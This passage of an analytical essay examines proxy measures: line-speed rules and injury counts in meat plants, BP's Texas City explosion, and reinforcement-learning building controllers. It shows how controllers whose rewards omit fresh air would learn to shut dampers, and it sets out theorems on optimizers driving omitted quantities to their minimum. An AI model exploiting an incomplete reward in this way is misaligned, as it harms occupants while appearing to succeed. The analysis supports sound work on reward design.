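FSIS published both studies on 10 January 2025 and announced in its *Constituent Update* (2025) that line speed was not "the leading factor" in workers' risk. The National Chicken Council, the industry's trade group, went further in *Independent Study Finds No Correlation between Poultry Evisceration Line Speed*, extending the finding in the title to "worker safety" as a whole. Hoosier Ag Today's *NPPC Welcomes Line Speed Study Results* quotes pork producers and the leaders of two congressional agriculture committees saying much the same.

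Three days later Julie Su, then acting labour secretary, drew a different lesson. In the Department of Labor's *Statement from Acting Labor Secretary on USDA study’s worker safety data* (2025), she stressed that pain and strain injuries were too common in these plants and often went unreported. Bloomberg Government's *USDA Line Speed Plan Tests Guardrails of Worker Safety Agency* later cited food-safety advocates at Vermont Law who argue that the plants in the study were fully staffed, unlike most plants. That may overstate the difference, since some of the workers interviewed for the study complained of being short-staffed. But these plants had more reason than most to hire enough people, because they knew that outsiders were watching and had to send FSIS data on worker safety every month to keep their faster lines.

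The two sides are mostly answering different questions. The industry is right that a cap on line speed protects workers poorly, because a slow line with too few people can hurt them as much as a fast one, but lifting the cap could still do harm, as the unions argue. The poultry study shows that a plant can run at 175 birds a minute without extra strain if it adds enough workers, but not that a plant will add them when nobody requires it to.

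### The 2026 proposals

On 19 February 2026, FSIS proposed to let all chicken plants in its newest inspection system run at up to 175 birds a minute, and turkey plants at up to 60 instead of 55. The proposal would also end the requirement that each plant attest yearly that it has a programme to monitor and document working conditions. In the agency's middle scenario, 58 poultry plants would speed up, for annual benefits of $386 million and costs of $202 million. A companion proposal, FSIS's *Maximum Line Speed Under the New Swine Slaughter Inspection System* (2026), would remove the speed limit for pork plants in the equivalent system.

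FSIS makes two arguments about workers. The first is a legal argument that Congress gave it authority over food, not over the safety of plant employees, and that a 2025 Supreme Court ruling frees it from analysing effects it cannot regulate. In 2021, a federal court in Minnesota struck down an earlier removal of the line speed limit for pork because the agency had ignored comments about worker safety.

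The other argument is that speed limits don't prevent injuries. FSIS overstates the poultry study's support for this. It asserts in the proposal that piece rates were similar across all the plants regardless of line speed, but Harris-Adamson and colleagues found this for most jobs, not all. FSIS also notes that plants can hold piece rates down by adding staff, and it "encourages" them to consider this.

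The proposal does not limit piece rates, and the agency that controls line speed disclaims responsibility for workers. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency with authority over worker safety, could limit piece rates, but in 2015 it rejected a petition for a standard on work speed in meat and poultry plants. OSHA replied that strain depends on force, posture and cold as well as line speed, and that it lacked the resources for so large a project.

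Under the proposal, an inspector could still slow the line if carcasses showed signs of contamination or were presented too badly to check. These controls, like those in the chip makers' clean rooms, respond to the condition of the product. FSIS has good evidence that faster lines don't increase contamination. A study of 97 chicken plants found no significant increase in *Salmonella* at higher speeds.

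The meat industry supports the change. The Meat Institute's *USDA FSIS Line Speed Rules will Improve Affordability of Pork and Poultry* predicts that companies will invest more and consumers will pay less. In the Safe Food Coalition's *Comments on Proposed Rule* (2026), consumer groups object that the pork proposal removes the limit without replacing it with any other protection for workers or food. The comment period closed on 20 April 2026. Bloomberg Government later described the plan as still in rulemaking, with unions prepared to sue if FSIS made it final. FSIS does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December 2026. Meanwhile, poultry plants that already have permission to run faster may continue to do so.

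### A low injury rate in painful jobs

A regulator could count injuries directly instead of measuring pace. The chicken industry prefers injury counts. According to The National Provisioner, a trade magazine, the National Chicken Council told FSIS that poultry plants had 2.4 recordable injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers in 2024. That rate was 90% lower than in 1994 and below the 3.3 for all food manufacturing.

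About 40% of the workers in the poultry study reported moderate to severe work-related pain in the past year. About 13% had seen a doctor for work-related pain, more than five times the industry's recordable rate. The two figures are not directly comparable, since the researchers chose strenuous jobs, and a visit to a doctor does not by itself make an injury recordable. But the choice of jobs probably can't explain the whole gap.

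Part of the explanation is that the official count usually leaves out injuries treated only with first aid. On-site staff in the poultry plants commonly treated pain with heat, ointments and ordinary painkillers, and 9% of the workers who got this kind of first aid kept getting it for more than ten weeks. As long as these workers keep doing their usual jobs, their pain may never enter the official count.

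Many workers also don't report their pain. In the poultry plants, 44% of those with work-related pain had told neither a supervisor nor the company nurse, and in the pork plants about a third hadn't reported theirs. The fall in the industry's recordable rate since 1994 may still reflect safer work, because machines have taken over some of the jobs. But we can't tell from that rate alone how much of the fall came from safer jobs and how much from unrecorded pain.

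### Texas City

Even an accurate injury rate can fail to reflect the greatest danger on a site. On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's Texas City refinery were restarting a unit that raises the octane of petrol. They pumped liquid into a tall distillation tower for hours without draining it. The tower's level gauge showed a low and falling level when the liquid had risen far above the gauge's range, and a separate high-level alarm did not sound. The tower overflowed into an old vent stack that opened straight to the air. The fuel formed a cloud and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. All 15 were contractors working in or near office trailers that the refinery had placed close to the unit.

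The US Chemical Safety Board's 2007 report found that BP had sought to cut the refinery's budget by 25% in 1999 and again for 2005, although much of the plant was in disrepair. Managers had passed up several chances to replace the vent stack with a flare, which would have burned the escaping fuel safely. The board concluded that BP had a false picture of the refinery's safety because it relied on the low rate of personal injuries.

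In January 2007, a panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, reached the same judgement after examining all five of BP's American refineries. The panel found that BP had made real progress in reducing everyday injuries but had mistaken it for evidence that the risk of major accidents was under control.

Personal safety concerns accidents such as slips, falls and cuts, which are fairly common and usually hurt one person at a time. Process safety means keeping flammable, toxic or highly pressurized material inside the equipment. A campaign to make people wear gloves and hold the handrail can lower the injury rate year after year while the pipes corrode. Cutting the maintenance budget may even reduce injuries for a while, because fewer people are working on the site with tools.

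The injury rate also reacts far too slowly to a rising risk of disaster. Suppose a well-kept refinery has one chance in 500 of a major explosion each year, and neglect raises this to one in 50. The probability of getting through ten years without an explosion is then

- well-kept refinery: (1 − 1/500)^10 ≈ 98%
- neglected refinery: (1 − 1/50)^10 ≈ 82%

The neglected refinery is ten times as dangerous, yet four times out of five its managers could point to a decade without an explosion.

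Engineers have responded by counting things that tend to go wrong before a disaster, which they call leading indicators. The safety board asked the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's standards body, and the steelworkers' union to develop a common set. The institute published it in 2010 as Recommended Practice 754. It has four tiers:

1. larger leaks and other unplanned releases of hazardous material
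2. smaller releases
3. challenges to the safety systems, such as a pressure-relief valve opening or a tank exceeding its safe level
4. lapses in upkeep and management, such as overdue inspections of critical equipment or unfinished training

Events in the lower tiers happen much more often than explosions, so a manager can see a trend within months. At Texas City, a count of broken alarms and faulty gauges would have been more informative than a count of sprained ankles. It is hard to prove that such indicators prevent disasters, since disasters are rare with or without them. The indicators can also give false reassurance if a company closes its overdue inspections by doing them badly, and companies mostly count these events themselves. The steelworkers' union withdrew from the drafting committee before the standard was finished.

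### Rewarding a low count

Many employers give bonuses or prizes to teams that go a month or a year without a recordable injury. The recorded count depends on two things:

recorded injuries = actual injuries × share that people report

A bonus for fewer recorded injuries rewards a drop in either injuries or reporting. Suppose 100 people are hurt in a year and 60% of them report it. If injuries rise to 120 but only 40% are reported, the recorded count falls from 60 to 48, and managers collect the bonus even though the workplace has become more dangerous. A team prize adds pressure from colleagues, because one worker's report costs everyone else the money.

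There is suggestive evidence that a goal of having no reported injuries discourages reporting. In 1999 Glenn Pransky and colleagues published a survey of 98 workers at three industrial plants. Fewer than 5% had officially reported a work-related injury or illness in the past year, but 30% had lost time or needed lighter duties because of one. Workers' reasons for not reporting included fear of reprisal, and managers described obstacles to reporting that the goal had created. The survey did not compare plants with and without such a goal, so it can't show how much the goal affected reporting.

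In 2012, the US Government Accountability Office found little research on whether safety incentive programmes affect injury reporting. The few studies that had tested this found no link, although several experts told the office that rewarding low injury rates can discourage workers from reporting injuries. Since 2018, OSHA has advised that employers may reward low injury rates if they also take steps to encourage reporting, such as rewarding workers who point out hazards.

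Workers also stay silent for reasons unrelated to bonuses. When the poultry researchers asked 258 workers why they had not reported their pain, a third said they could take care of it themselves, a fifth said it was very mild, and 11% didn't know how to report it. Only 7% said they were afraid of getting into trouble or losing their job. The true share who were afraid may be higher, since the interviews took place at the plant and more than a quarter of the workers gave some other reason or declined to answer. One worker kept quiet "so I can keep working to maintain my pay", which is also a financial incentive, though not one created by a safety program.

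A plant that abolished its safety bonus would therefore still fail to record much of its workers' pain. The bonus probably makes injury records less accurate, and it does the most damage when the injury count also determines a manager's pay, because managers can influence what gets recorded. Federal inspectors found unrecorded injuries at some Amazon warehouses, though the company blames clerical errors.

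### What a good safety measure needs

A measure of safety should be close to the cause of the harm, so that improving the number also improves the workplace. It should cover disasters that are too rare to appear in last year's count. And the person who records it should not gain or lose by the result. None of the usual measures does well on all three:

| Measure | How close is it to the cause? | Does it cover rare disasters? | Who usually records it? |
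|---|---|---|---|
| Line speed | Not very, because staffing varies | No | Government inspectors |
| Piece rate | Close for strained hands | No | In these plants, visiting researchers |
| Recordable injury rate | It counts harm only afterwards | No | The employer |
| Leaks and faulty safety equipment | Close for fires and explosions | Yes, indirectly | The employer |

The table helps explain why people argued about line speed for so long. Line speed is a very indirect measure of strain, but an inspector with no stake in the plant's output already checks it. Piece rate is a better measure, but someone has to film each job and count the pieces.

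Even piece rate measures only part of the harm. In the poultry plants, researchers assessed 32 workers as they stacked heavy boxes, and 31 exceeded the recommended lifting limit. A count of chickens per minute would not measure this strain. In about a fifth of the jobs tested for peracetic acid, workers breathed more than the recommended amount. Plants use this chemical to kill bacteria on the meat, and it irritates the eyes and lungs. Reducing the exposure requires better ventilation and less acid, regardless of the pace of work.

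A fixed limit on piece rate could also cause new problems when the work changed. Cutting with a blunt knife takes more force, and one worker told the researchers that people get tired when the chickens are bigger. A limit on the strain score would account for such changes, and a plant could meet it by sharpening knives, adding staff or slowing the line. But measuring the score takes muscle sensors and trained staff. A reasonable compromise, which Harris-Adamson and colleagues partly recommend, is for specialists to use the strain score to work out a safe piece rate for each job. An inspector could then check the rate with a stopwatch, and the specialists could measure again when the birds or tools change.

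Finding someone independent to record the data may be the hardest part. When FSIS first reviewed worker-safety data from pork plants with faster lines, it judged the data too weak to show how speed affected workers. Outside researchers had to measure the effect with cameras and sensors, and their visits are over. In March 2025, two months after the studies appeared, FSIS stopped requiring the faster poultry plants to send it any worker-safety data. If one of those plants now cuts a crew from five to four, the agency's records will still show the same line speed.

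## Weights and limits: the rewards of learned building controllers

An engineer has to write a machine-learned building controller's objective as a formula before training can begin. This makes the objective much easier to inspect than work rates at Amazon, which denies having fixed quotas, or at a chicken plant, where official records don't show how many birds each worker handles. In recent papers, the formula usually includes energy and temperature but leaves out fresh air.

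Many of these controllers are trained by reinforcement learning. The software tries an action, usually in a simulated building, and receives a numerical score called a reward. Over many thousands of attempts, it shifts towards the actions that score best. Its training doesn't include what a damper is for, so it will maintain the fresh air supply only if doing so raises the score or if something outside the reward prevents a cut.

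### The usual reward

Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings*, trained controllers for a simulated version of eight small houses in Morocco. Every ten minutes the controller chooses the temperatures at which heating and cooling start in each house. Its reward is

reward = −w × a × (power used) − (1 − w) × b × (degrees outside 20–26°C, summed over the houses)

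The weight w sets how much energy counts relative to comfort, and a and b are constants that bring watts and degrees to a similar scale. The best possible score is zero, which a controller gets if it uses no power while every house stays within the band.

Ziadi and colleagues call the temperature penalty a standard choice in this field. Close variants appear in *Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model* (2026), *Quantifying the Energy Floor* (2026), *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *Reinforcement Learning (RL) Meets Urban Climate Modeling* (2025), a study of five cities by Yu, Schreck and colleagues.

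| Source | Simulated building | What lowers the score for energy | What lowers the score for comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziadi and colleagues | Eight houses | Power | Degrees outside 20–26°C |
| *Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model* | Data centre | Power | Degrees outside 20–26°C |
| *Quantifying the Energy Floor* | One building | Energy cost and carbon emissions | Temperatures outside a band, in occupied periods |
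| *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* | Several buildings | Carbon emissions | Temperatures outside a band |
| Yu and colleagues | Typical buildings in five cities | Heating and cooling energy | Temperatures outside 18–24°C |

The data centre's reward protects servers, which don't need fresh air. The reward for the Moroccan houses uses essentially the same formula, although the houses have up to 35 people in them.

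Ziadi and colleagues' controllers receive 84 numbers at each step, including the humidity and the number of people in each house, but neither of these affects the reward. The researchers explain that a fuller measure of comfort, including humidity and air movement, would need sensors that the real test houses lack.

The comfort term can leave people out too. In *Quantifying the Energy Floor*, temperature has no effect on the comfort score when the building counts as unoccupied. If a timetable determines occupancy, a cleaner working after hours may be cold without any effect on the score.

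### How often air quality counts

Five papers are too few to show what is typical. *AI-driven HVAC control optimisation for enhancing energy efficiency and indoor environmental quality*, a July 2026 review by Otoo, Lu and colleagues, covers 143 studies of machine learning in building control published between 2020 and 2025. None of them dealt with lighting or noise, but some addressed air quality. Of the 17 key reinforcement learning studies described in the review's tables, five report a result for carbon dioxide, and none reports one for humidity on its own or for any other pollutant.

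The gap seems to come more from habit than from any technical obstacle. One study in the review used machine learning to ventilate lifts in China, with the aim of reducing both infection risk and energy use. It reported a 59% energy saving while keeping the probability of infection below 1.2%.

Temperature may not be what bothers people most. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of two non-residential buildings in Norway. Poor air quality and a lack of natural light each scored 9 out of 10 as influences on comfort, and uncomfortable temperatures scored 8. Two buildings are a small sample, but the result does not support treating temperature as the whole of comfort.

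### What a closed damper saves

Suppose it is 1°C outside and a controller keeps an office at 21°C. Each person gets 10 L/s of outdoor air, which the building has to warm by 20°C. A litre of air weighs about 1.2 grams, and warming a gram by one degree takes about 1 joule, so the heating needed is

10 × 1.2 × 1 × 20 = 240 W per person

Cutting the outdoor air supply from 10 to 2.5 L/s per person reduces the power needed to heat that air from 240 W to 60 W per person, which saves 5.4 kW in a room of 30 people. The heating still holds the room at 21°C, so the temperature penalty is zero in both cases. Carbon dioxide settles at about 2,000 ppm above the outdoor level instead of 500 ppm, but the usual reward has no term for carbon dioxide.

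Every further cut in outdoor air also raises the score. If the controller can move the damper and nothing else limits it, training will push it towards closing the damper completely. On a mild day when the office needs cooling, the same reward favours opening the damper wide. People would get plenty of fresh air in spring and almost none in midwinter, when influenza is most common.

Many published controllers can't cut ventilation to save energy because their designers never gave them control of the damper. Ziadi and colleagues' controllers choose only temperatures. Yu and colleagues' controller also chooses the ventilation, on a scale from 0.3 to 0.5, but its reward counts only energy and temperature, so only the lower limit protects the air. That limit is also the model's ordinary setting, so the controller can never ventilate less than usual.

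That floor works, but it is easy to remove by accident. An engineer looking for more savings might widen the scale to start at zero. With the same reward function, the controller would then score higher by shutting off the air in cold weather.

### When breaking a penalty pays

An engineer could instead add a penalty for supplying less than 10 L/s per person. Suppose the reward counts energy in watts and subtracts a fixed number of points for each L/s that is missing. When it is 20°C colder outside than inside, each L/s costs 24 W to heat. A penalty of 15 points is then too small, and the controller scores best by cutting off the air entirely. A penalty of 30 points keeps the air on, but only until the weather gets colder:

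| How much colder it is outside | Energy saved per L/s cut | Best choice with a penalty of 15 | Best choice with a penalty of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10°C | 12 W | Full supply | Full supply |
| 20°C | 24 W | No outdoor air | Full supply |
| 30°C | 36 W | No outdoor air | No outdoor air |

This is the same problem as with the office manager's penalty in Boston and Albuquerque, except that here it can come and go in a single building as the weather changes. An engineer who tested the controller in October might not notice it.

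Penalties often use the square of the shortfall, which hurts a large violation far more than a small one. This prevents the sudden shut-off but makes a small violation nearly certain. If the penalty is 4 points times the square of the missing L/s, the controller's net gain from a shortfall of s is

24s − 4s²

which is largest at s = 3. Each person gets 7 L/s instead of 10 whenever it is 20°C colder outside, and 8.5 when it is 10°C colder.

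A fixed penalty works if it exceeds the largest saving possible in any weather. A penalty of 100 points per L/s would work in any cold that could actually occur. But a penalty that large would act as a limit, and it would be simpler to write it as one.

The penalty for a violation is hard to judge from a published weight. The data-centre reward gives energy and temperature equal weights of 0.5, but it also multiplies the energy term by 1 and the temperature term by 0.005, then divides each by a further constant. *Quantifying the Energy Floor* is easier to interpret because each of its reward terms runs from zero to one in size. It gives comfort a weight of 0.2, and energy cost and carbon 0.4 each. If carbon rises and falls with energy use, the worst possible comfort score reduces the reward no more than running the equipment at a quarter of its capacity does.

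The controller trained on that reward still had no comfort violations, at an energy cost of $37.18 a day. A small weight permits violations, but whether they happen depends on how much energy they would save, and in that building they would evidently have saved too little.

Whether a controller counts as an improvement can also depend on the weight. Yu and colleagues trained their controller with a weight of 0.1 on energy, and it generally made buildings more comfortable by using more energy. When they rescored the results with other weights, the controller beat the default settings in London and New York only when energy's weight was below about 0.5. It did better in Singapore, but the default there was a weak baseline because it did not start the air conditioning until the room reached 107°C.

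A single total can hide who bears the discomfort. Ziadi and colleagues compared two learned controllers with an ordinary rule-based one over a simulated year:

| Controller | Energy saved | Time with at least one house outside 20–26°C |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | – | 46.6% |
| Learned, more cautious | 2.4% | 15.4% |
| Learned, more economical | 27.6% | 37.8% |

The economical controller looks better than the rules on both counts, but it served the most crowded house worst. That house was an average of 1.2°C outside the band over the year, more than twice the figure for the typical house. Eight people share 16 square metres there, and the researchers explain that the controller failed to anticipate how quickly their body heat warmed the rooms. The reward did little to correct this because it adds up houses rather than people, so these eight count for no more than the three people in a house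 next door.

Ziadi and colleagues also tried to prove mathematically that the cautious controller is safe, meaning that once every house is inside the band, they all stay there. The proof covers only temperature, and it is hard to reconcile with a year in which at least one house was outside the band 15.4% of the time.

### An override at 1,000 ppm

Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Python Framework for Direct PPO-based Control of AHUs*, complain that most reinforcement learning for buildings treats air quality as a penalty. They made it a limit instead. Their simulated building holds 70 to 150 people, and the learned controller chooses how hard to run the fan. Its reward depends only on how far the room is from 22°C. A separate rule calculates how much outdoor air would keep carbon dioxide at 1,000 ppm:

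outdoor air needed = people × 0.01 L/s ÷ (0.001 − 0.0004) ≈ 16.7 L/s per person

The system then delivers either this minimum airflow or the airflow the controller requested, whichever is larger. If the controller requests no air while 150 people are inside, the fan still supplies 2,500 L/s. The controller therefore can't reduce airflow below the minimum, whatever weights its reward uses.

The simulation is a weaker test of the override than it seems, because the reward contains no energy term and so gave the controller no incentive to turn the fan off. A better test would be to train the controller to save energy and then check whether the override holds.

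With a fixed share of outdoor air, the learned controller used 2,762 kWh for a day's cooling and a conventional controller used 2,760, so learning saved no energy. The saving of about 6% came from a second version, which cut the outdoor air to what the 1,000 ppm limit required and could bring in more when the weather allowed free cooling. At busy times, carbon dioxide had stayed below 910 ppm under the first version. Under the second it tracked 1,000 ppm, which implies about 15% less outdoor air per person at those times. The limit had become the target, as ASHRAE's minimum rates did after 1975. The researchers describe this as the best possible air quality, with the lowest carbon dioxide, but the results they report show that the level rose.

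The target of 16.7 L/s per person is still generous by the standards of most offices, but this seems to be accidental. The rule assumes that each person breathes out 0.01 L/s of carbon dioxide, about twice the usual figure for office work. If people breathed out 0.005 L/s, the same airflow would hold the room at about 700 ppm. A version that used a sensor to hold the actual level at 1,000 ppm would then supply only 8.3 L/s per person.

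A real building would also need a people counter or a carbon dioxide sensor to estimate how many people are inside, and either can be wrong. The simulated rule gets the exact number from a timetable.

Even with perfect information, the override protects only against hazards that rise and fall with carbon dioxide, which excludes fumes from furniture and infection from someone with influenza. If four people were working late in a building of 1,200 cubic metres, the override would require about 67 L/s of ventilation, enough to replace the air once every five hours. A minimum ventilation rate based on floor area would partly fix this. The override also does nothing about humidity, which the simulation calculates but neither the reward nor the limit includes.

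### Trials in real buildings

Little of this has been tested in real buildings. Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, found 104 papers describing 206 field tests of advanced controllers. Only 23 of the tests used reinforcement learning; the rest used model predictive control, which plans ahead with an explicit model of the building. The reviewers judged that 71% of the papers used methods that could give unreliable results, such as tests shorter than a week. The remaining papers reported average cost savings of 13% in commercial buildings and 16% in homes.

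Otoo and colleagues report average energy savings of 40%, but only 8 of the 130 studies in their review had gone beyond simulation. The other review reports cost savings and covers different studies, but the gap between the two results is wide enough to suggest that simulations overstate how much these controllers save.

The best-known trial of reinforcement learning in building control took place at two sites in 2021. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes how Google's DeepMind and the equipment company Trane used it to run the chiller plants, which make cold water for air conditioning. One plant served part of a university campus, and the other served a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. The reward was the negative of the plant's energy use over five minutes. Everything else the building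 managers cared about went into limits, 59 on the controller's actions and 24 on the resulting conditions, such as temperatures and flow rates.

Every five minutes the controller went through these steps:

1. It generated about 100,000 combinations of settings that respected all the limits on actions.
2. Neural networks predicted the energy use of each combination and its effect on the 24 limited conditions.
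3. The controller discarded any combination that might break a limit, with an extra margin where the predictions were uncertain.
4. It usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, and occasionally tried another in order to learn.

Luo and colleagues considered using penalties but found it "very hard to elicit specific penalty values". Limits were also difficult to set, because a building manager could easily recognize a problem when shown one but could not list every possible problem in advance. Some sets of limits left the controller with no permitted action, and some were so tight that the old controller broke them too, so the team revised them with Trane. They wanted limits that met the customer's needs and gave the controller "ample room for optimization". That aim is reasonable, but it means that people looking for savings helped decide how strict the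 limits should be.

The trial lasted three months at each site. The learned controller and Trane's existing one ran on alternate days so that both faced similar weather. The learned controller used 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the complex. It kept conditions within the limits most of the time, about as often as the existing controller did, and Luo and colleagues infer from this that people were equally comfortable. That is fair evidence about temperature, assuming the managers chose sensible limits. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the evidence as two live experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout, and adds that the learned controller switched the plant back to the ordinary rules when it could find no safe action.

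The trial could not show whether a controller rewarded for saving energy would cut the supply of fresh air, because it controlled a chiller plant, which cools water, and not the dampers that let in outdoor air. The controller was most likely to cause discomfort by making rooms warm or humid, since warmer chilled water cools the air less and removes less moisture from it.

Otoo and colleagues report that in a later trial, Silvestri and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning in a building with offices and a laboratory in Dübendorf, Switzerland. The controller cut energy use by 15–50% and temperature violations by 25%, and it is encouraging that both improved. But it operated heating valves, so it also had no direct way to reduce the outdoor air. In an earlier trial in Singapore, a predictive controller based on a neural network saved 58.5% of cooling energy in an office and 36.7% in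 a lecture theatre. The review's comfort result for the Singapore trial is a prediction of how warm people would feel.

One of the deployed systems, a machine-learning model, did reduce airflow in a hospital operating room. According to Otoo and colleagues, it cut ventilation by 26%, from about 7,960 to 5,910 cubic metres an hour, and fan power by 36%. Operating rooms often get more air than they need, so the cut may have been safe. But the review gives no figures for air cleanliness or infections, which matter far more in an operating room than electricity does.

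None of these trials or reviews reports that a learned controller made anyone ill. This is only mildly reassuring, because there have been few trials, most of the controllers described here could not adjust the fresh air supply, and the published results mostly concern energy and temperature. A controller that gave a tenth of the occupants headaches could have produced the same results. The field's priorities also seem unlikely to change soon. The new objectives Khabbazi and colleagues recommend for future work are cutting peak demand, taking advantage of changing electricity prices and supporting the grid.

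The two chiller plants alternated controllers day by day, much as the Montreal ventilation trial switched weekly. With little extra effort, researchers could learn more from a future trial that let the controller move the dampers, but not below a firm minimum. They could measure carbon dioxide and send occupants a short questionnaire each afternoon about headaches and stuffiness. Infections would be harder to study this way, because people might not fall ill until the other controller had taken over.

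## Does optimizing part of what matters harm the rest?

Nobody has shown that a learned controller made anyone ill, and in several of the older cases the evidence of harm is in dispute. There may still be a general reason to expect harm when an optimizer works on only part of what people want. The usual argument has four premises:

1. The omitted quantity trades off against the measured one, as when less fresh air means a lower energy bill.
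2. Nothing else holds the omitted quantity up.
3. The optimizer is strong enough to use up the harmless gains, such as switching off fans in an empty building.
4. The loss outweighs the gain.

If all four premises are true, an optimizer that does exactly what its owner asked will eventually leave people worse off. But each premise is a claim about a particular building or workplace, and any of them can be false.

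### Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turned a version of this argument into theorems. They write about a human and a robot, but the mathematics fits an employer and a manager equally well. They assume that:

- A state of the world is a list of L quantities, s = (s₁, …, s_L), such as energy saved, fresh air and quiet. Each quantity i has a lowest possible level, bᵢ.
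- A state is feasible if C(s) ≤ 0. C is continuous and rises whenever any quantity rises, so everything good uses up resources.
- The true value of a state is U(s), which is also continuous and rises with every quantity.
- The optimizer has a proxy objective, Ũ, which depends on only J of the quantities, where J is less than L. It is continuous, rises with each of those J quantities and never changes.
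- The optimizer moves the world along a continuous path of feasible states. With unlimited time it brings Ũ as high as the feasible states allow.
- People cannot change the world except through the optimizer.

The first theorem concerns what happens to the omitted quantities. If the path settles at a final state s*, then

s*ₖ = bₖ for every quantity k that the objective omits

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the optimizer has finished and air quality is still above its lowest level. Making the air slightly worse would free some resources that the optimizer could use to save more energy, so it cannot have finished.

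This need not be bad. The omitted quantity might be the shine on the lobby floor, which the tenants would happily give up for a lower rent. The second theorem identifies when the result is bad. It concerns the states that are both affordable and at least as good as some level u:

{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell require this set to be compact for every u, which here means closed and bounded. Roughly, anyone who changes the world far enough in any direction either runs out of resources or brings its value below u. They prove that this condition holds if and only if, for every level u, every proxy objective of the kind described and every omitted quantity k, there is some threshold B such that

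if bₖ < B, then true value ends at or below u

Since u can be arbitrarily low, the loss has no limit if even one omitted quantity can fall far enough. One way to meet the condition is diminishing returns, where each further unit of resources spent on a quantity adds less value than the last.

These assumptions include all four premises. C creates the trade-off, because increasing anything good uses limited resources. Nothing stops the omitted quantities from falling until they reach their lowest possible levels. The optimizer is as strong as possible, and the compactness condition, together with a low enough bₖ, ensures that the loss outweighs the gain.

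### A worked example

Let s be the energy a building saves and a the quality of its air, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the equipment allows any combination with s² + a² ≤ 1, and the true value is s + a. The objective is s alone. Raising it along the boundary gives:

| Energy saving (s) | Air quality (a) | True value (s + a) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.92 | 1.32 |
| 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
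| 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 1.26 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

At first the owner saves a lot of energy with very little loss of air quality. The last 0.05 of energy saving lowers air quality by 0.31, about six times as much. Real ventilation follows a similar pattern, because each L/s of fresh air takes about the same energy to heat but matters more when there is little fresh air left.

A floor of a ≥ 0.6 stops the optimizer at s = 0.8, where the value is 1.4, 1% below the best possible. The floor doesn't have to be exact, since any floor between 0.3 and 0.95 gives a value of at least 1.25. But the owner does have to know that air needs a floor.

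The example is gentler than the second theorem because air quality cannot fall below zero. The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, uses a boundary that removes this protection:

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, with true value x + y

Let x be energy saving, y be air quality, and x + y be the total value. The best feasible point is x = y ≈ 3.3, where the total is about 6.6. If y cannot fall below 0, an optimizer that raises only x reaches about x = 4.25 with y = 0, so the total is about 4.25. If y can fall to −10, x reaches about 4.32 and the total is about −5.7. Lowering the limit on y from 0 to −10 therefore adds only 0.07 units of energy saving and loses ten units of air quality.

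### Worse than what?

In the first example, a building that starts at s = 0 has a value of 1 both before and after complete optimization. The owner has passed up a better outcome but is no worse off. The value rises from 0.8 to 1 for a building that starts at s = a = 0.4, perhaps with badly adjusted equipment, and falls from 1.2 to 1 for one that starts at s = a = 0.6.

Neth objects that the second theorem guarantees a loss only if some omitted quantity can fall low enough, and in many situations it can't. Neth also objects that the compactness condition excludes any measure of value with a worst possible level, although people can surely be harmed even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

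Neth proposes a replacement condition, Actual Balance, which holds if some omitted quantity is currently above its lowest level and every feasible state with that quantity at its lowest level is worse than today's state. Combined with the first theorem, this implies that complete optimization leaves people worse off than they are now. The condition requires only a ranking of states, so harms such as headaches don't need a dollar value.

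Actual Balance seems more useful for buildings than compactness. Suppose an office gets 20 cfm of outdoor air per person. If the lowest possible level is no outdoor air, Actual Balance holds, because an office with none would surely be worse than today's however much energy it saved. If a standard sets a minimum of 5 cfm, Actual Balance holds only if offices at 5 cfm are worse overall than offices at 20, and hardly anyone has studied that comparison.

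Both theorems also describe only where the process ends, not how fast it gets there, so an owner can't use them to predict whether the harm will arrive in a month or a century.

### Paying for one task among several

Economists had reached a similar conclusion about people. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an employee who divides her effort between tasks, only some of which her employer can measure. A strong reward for the measured task draws effort away from the others. The paper's main example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and writing.

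Suppose a machine operator produces items, which the employer can count, and also looks after the machine, which the employer can't measure. If the count is exact, or the operator doesn't mind risk, the best reward per item is

α = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂)

B₁ is what one more item is worth to the employer, and B₂ is what one more unit of care is worth. The fraction is the amount of care the operator gives up for each extra item, and it comes from her cost of effort. If an item is worth 10 cents, a unit of care is worth 30 cents and each extra item reduces care by a fifth of a unit, the best reward is 10 − 6 = 4 cents per item. If each item reduces care by two fifths of a unit, the formula gives −2 cents. An operator can usually slow down without extra effort, so when the formula gives a negative number, the employer should pay a flat wage. When the count is noisy and the operator dislikes risk,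 the best reward is even closer to zero.

Holmstrom and Milgrom therefore advise weakening the reward for the measured task, and sometimes dropping it. They use this to explain why home-remodelling contracts rarely pay a bonus for finishing on time. A bonus would make the builder hurry, and the homeowner can't measure attention to detail. Commercial contracts include these bonuses more often, probably because commercial buyers can specify and check the quality. The advice works only if people do some unmeasured work without a reward, as Holmstrom and Milgrom assume they will.

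The result reverses when one task makes the other easier. C₁₂ is then negative, and the employer should reward the measured task more strongly than if it were the only task. For example, if a tidy workstation makes an operator both faster and safer, paying for speed may also improve safety.

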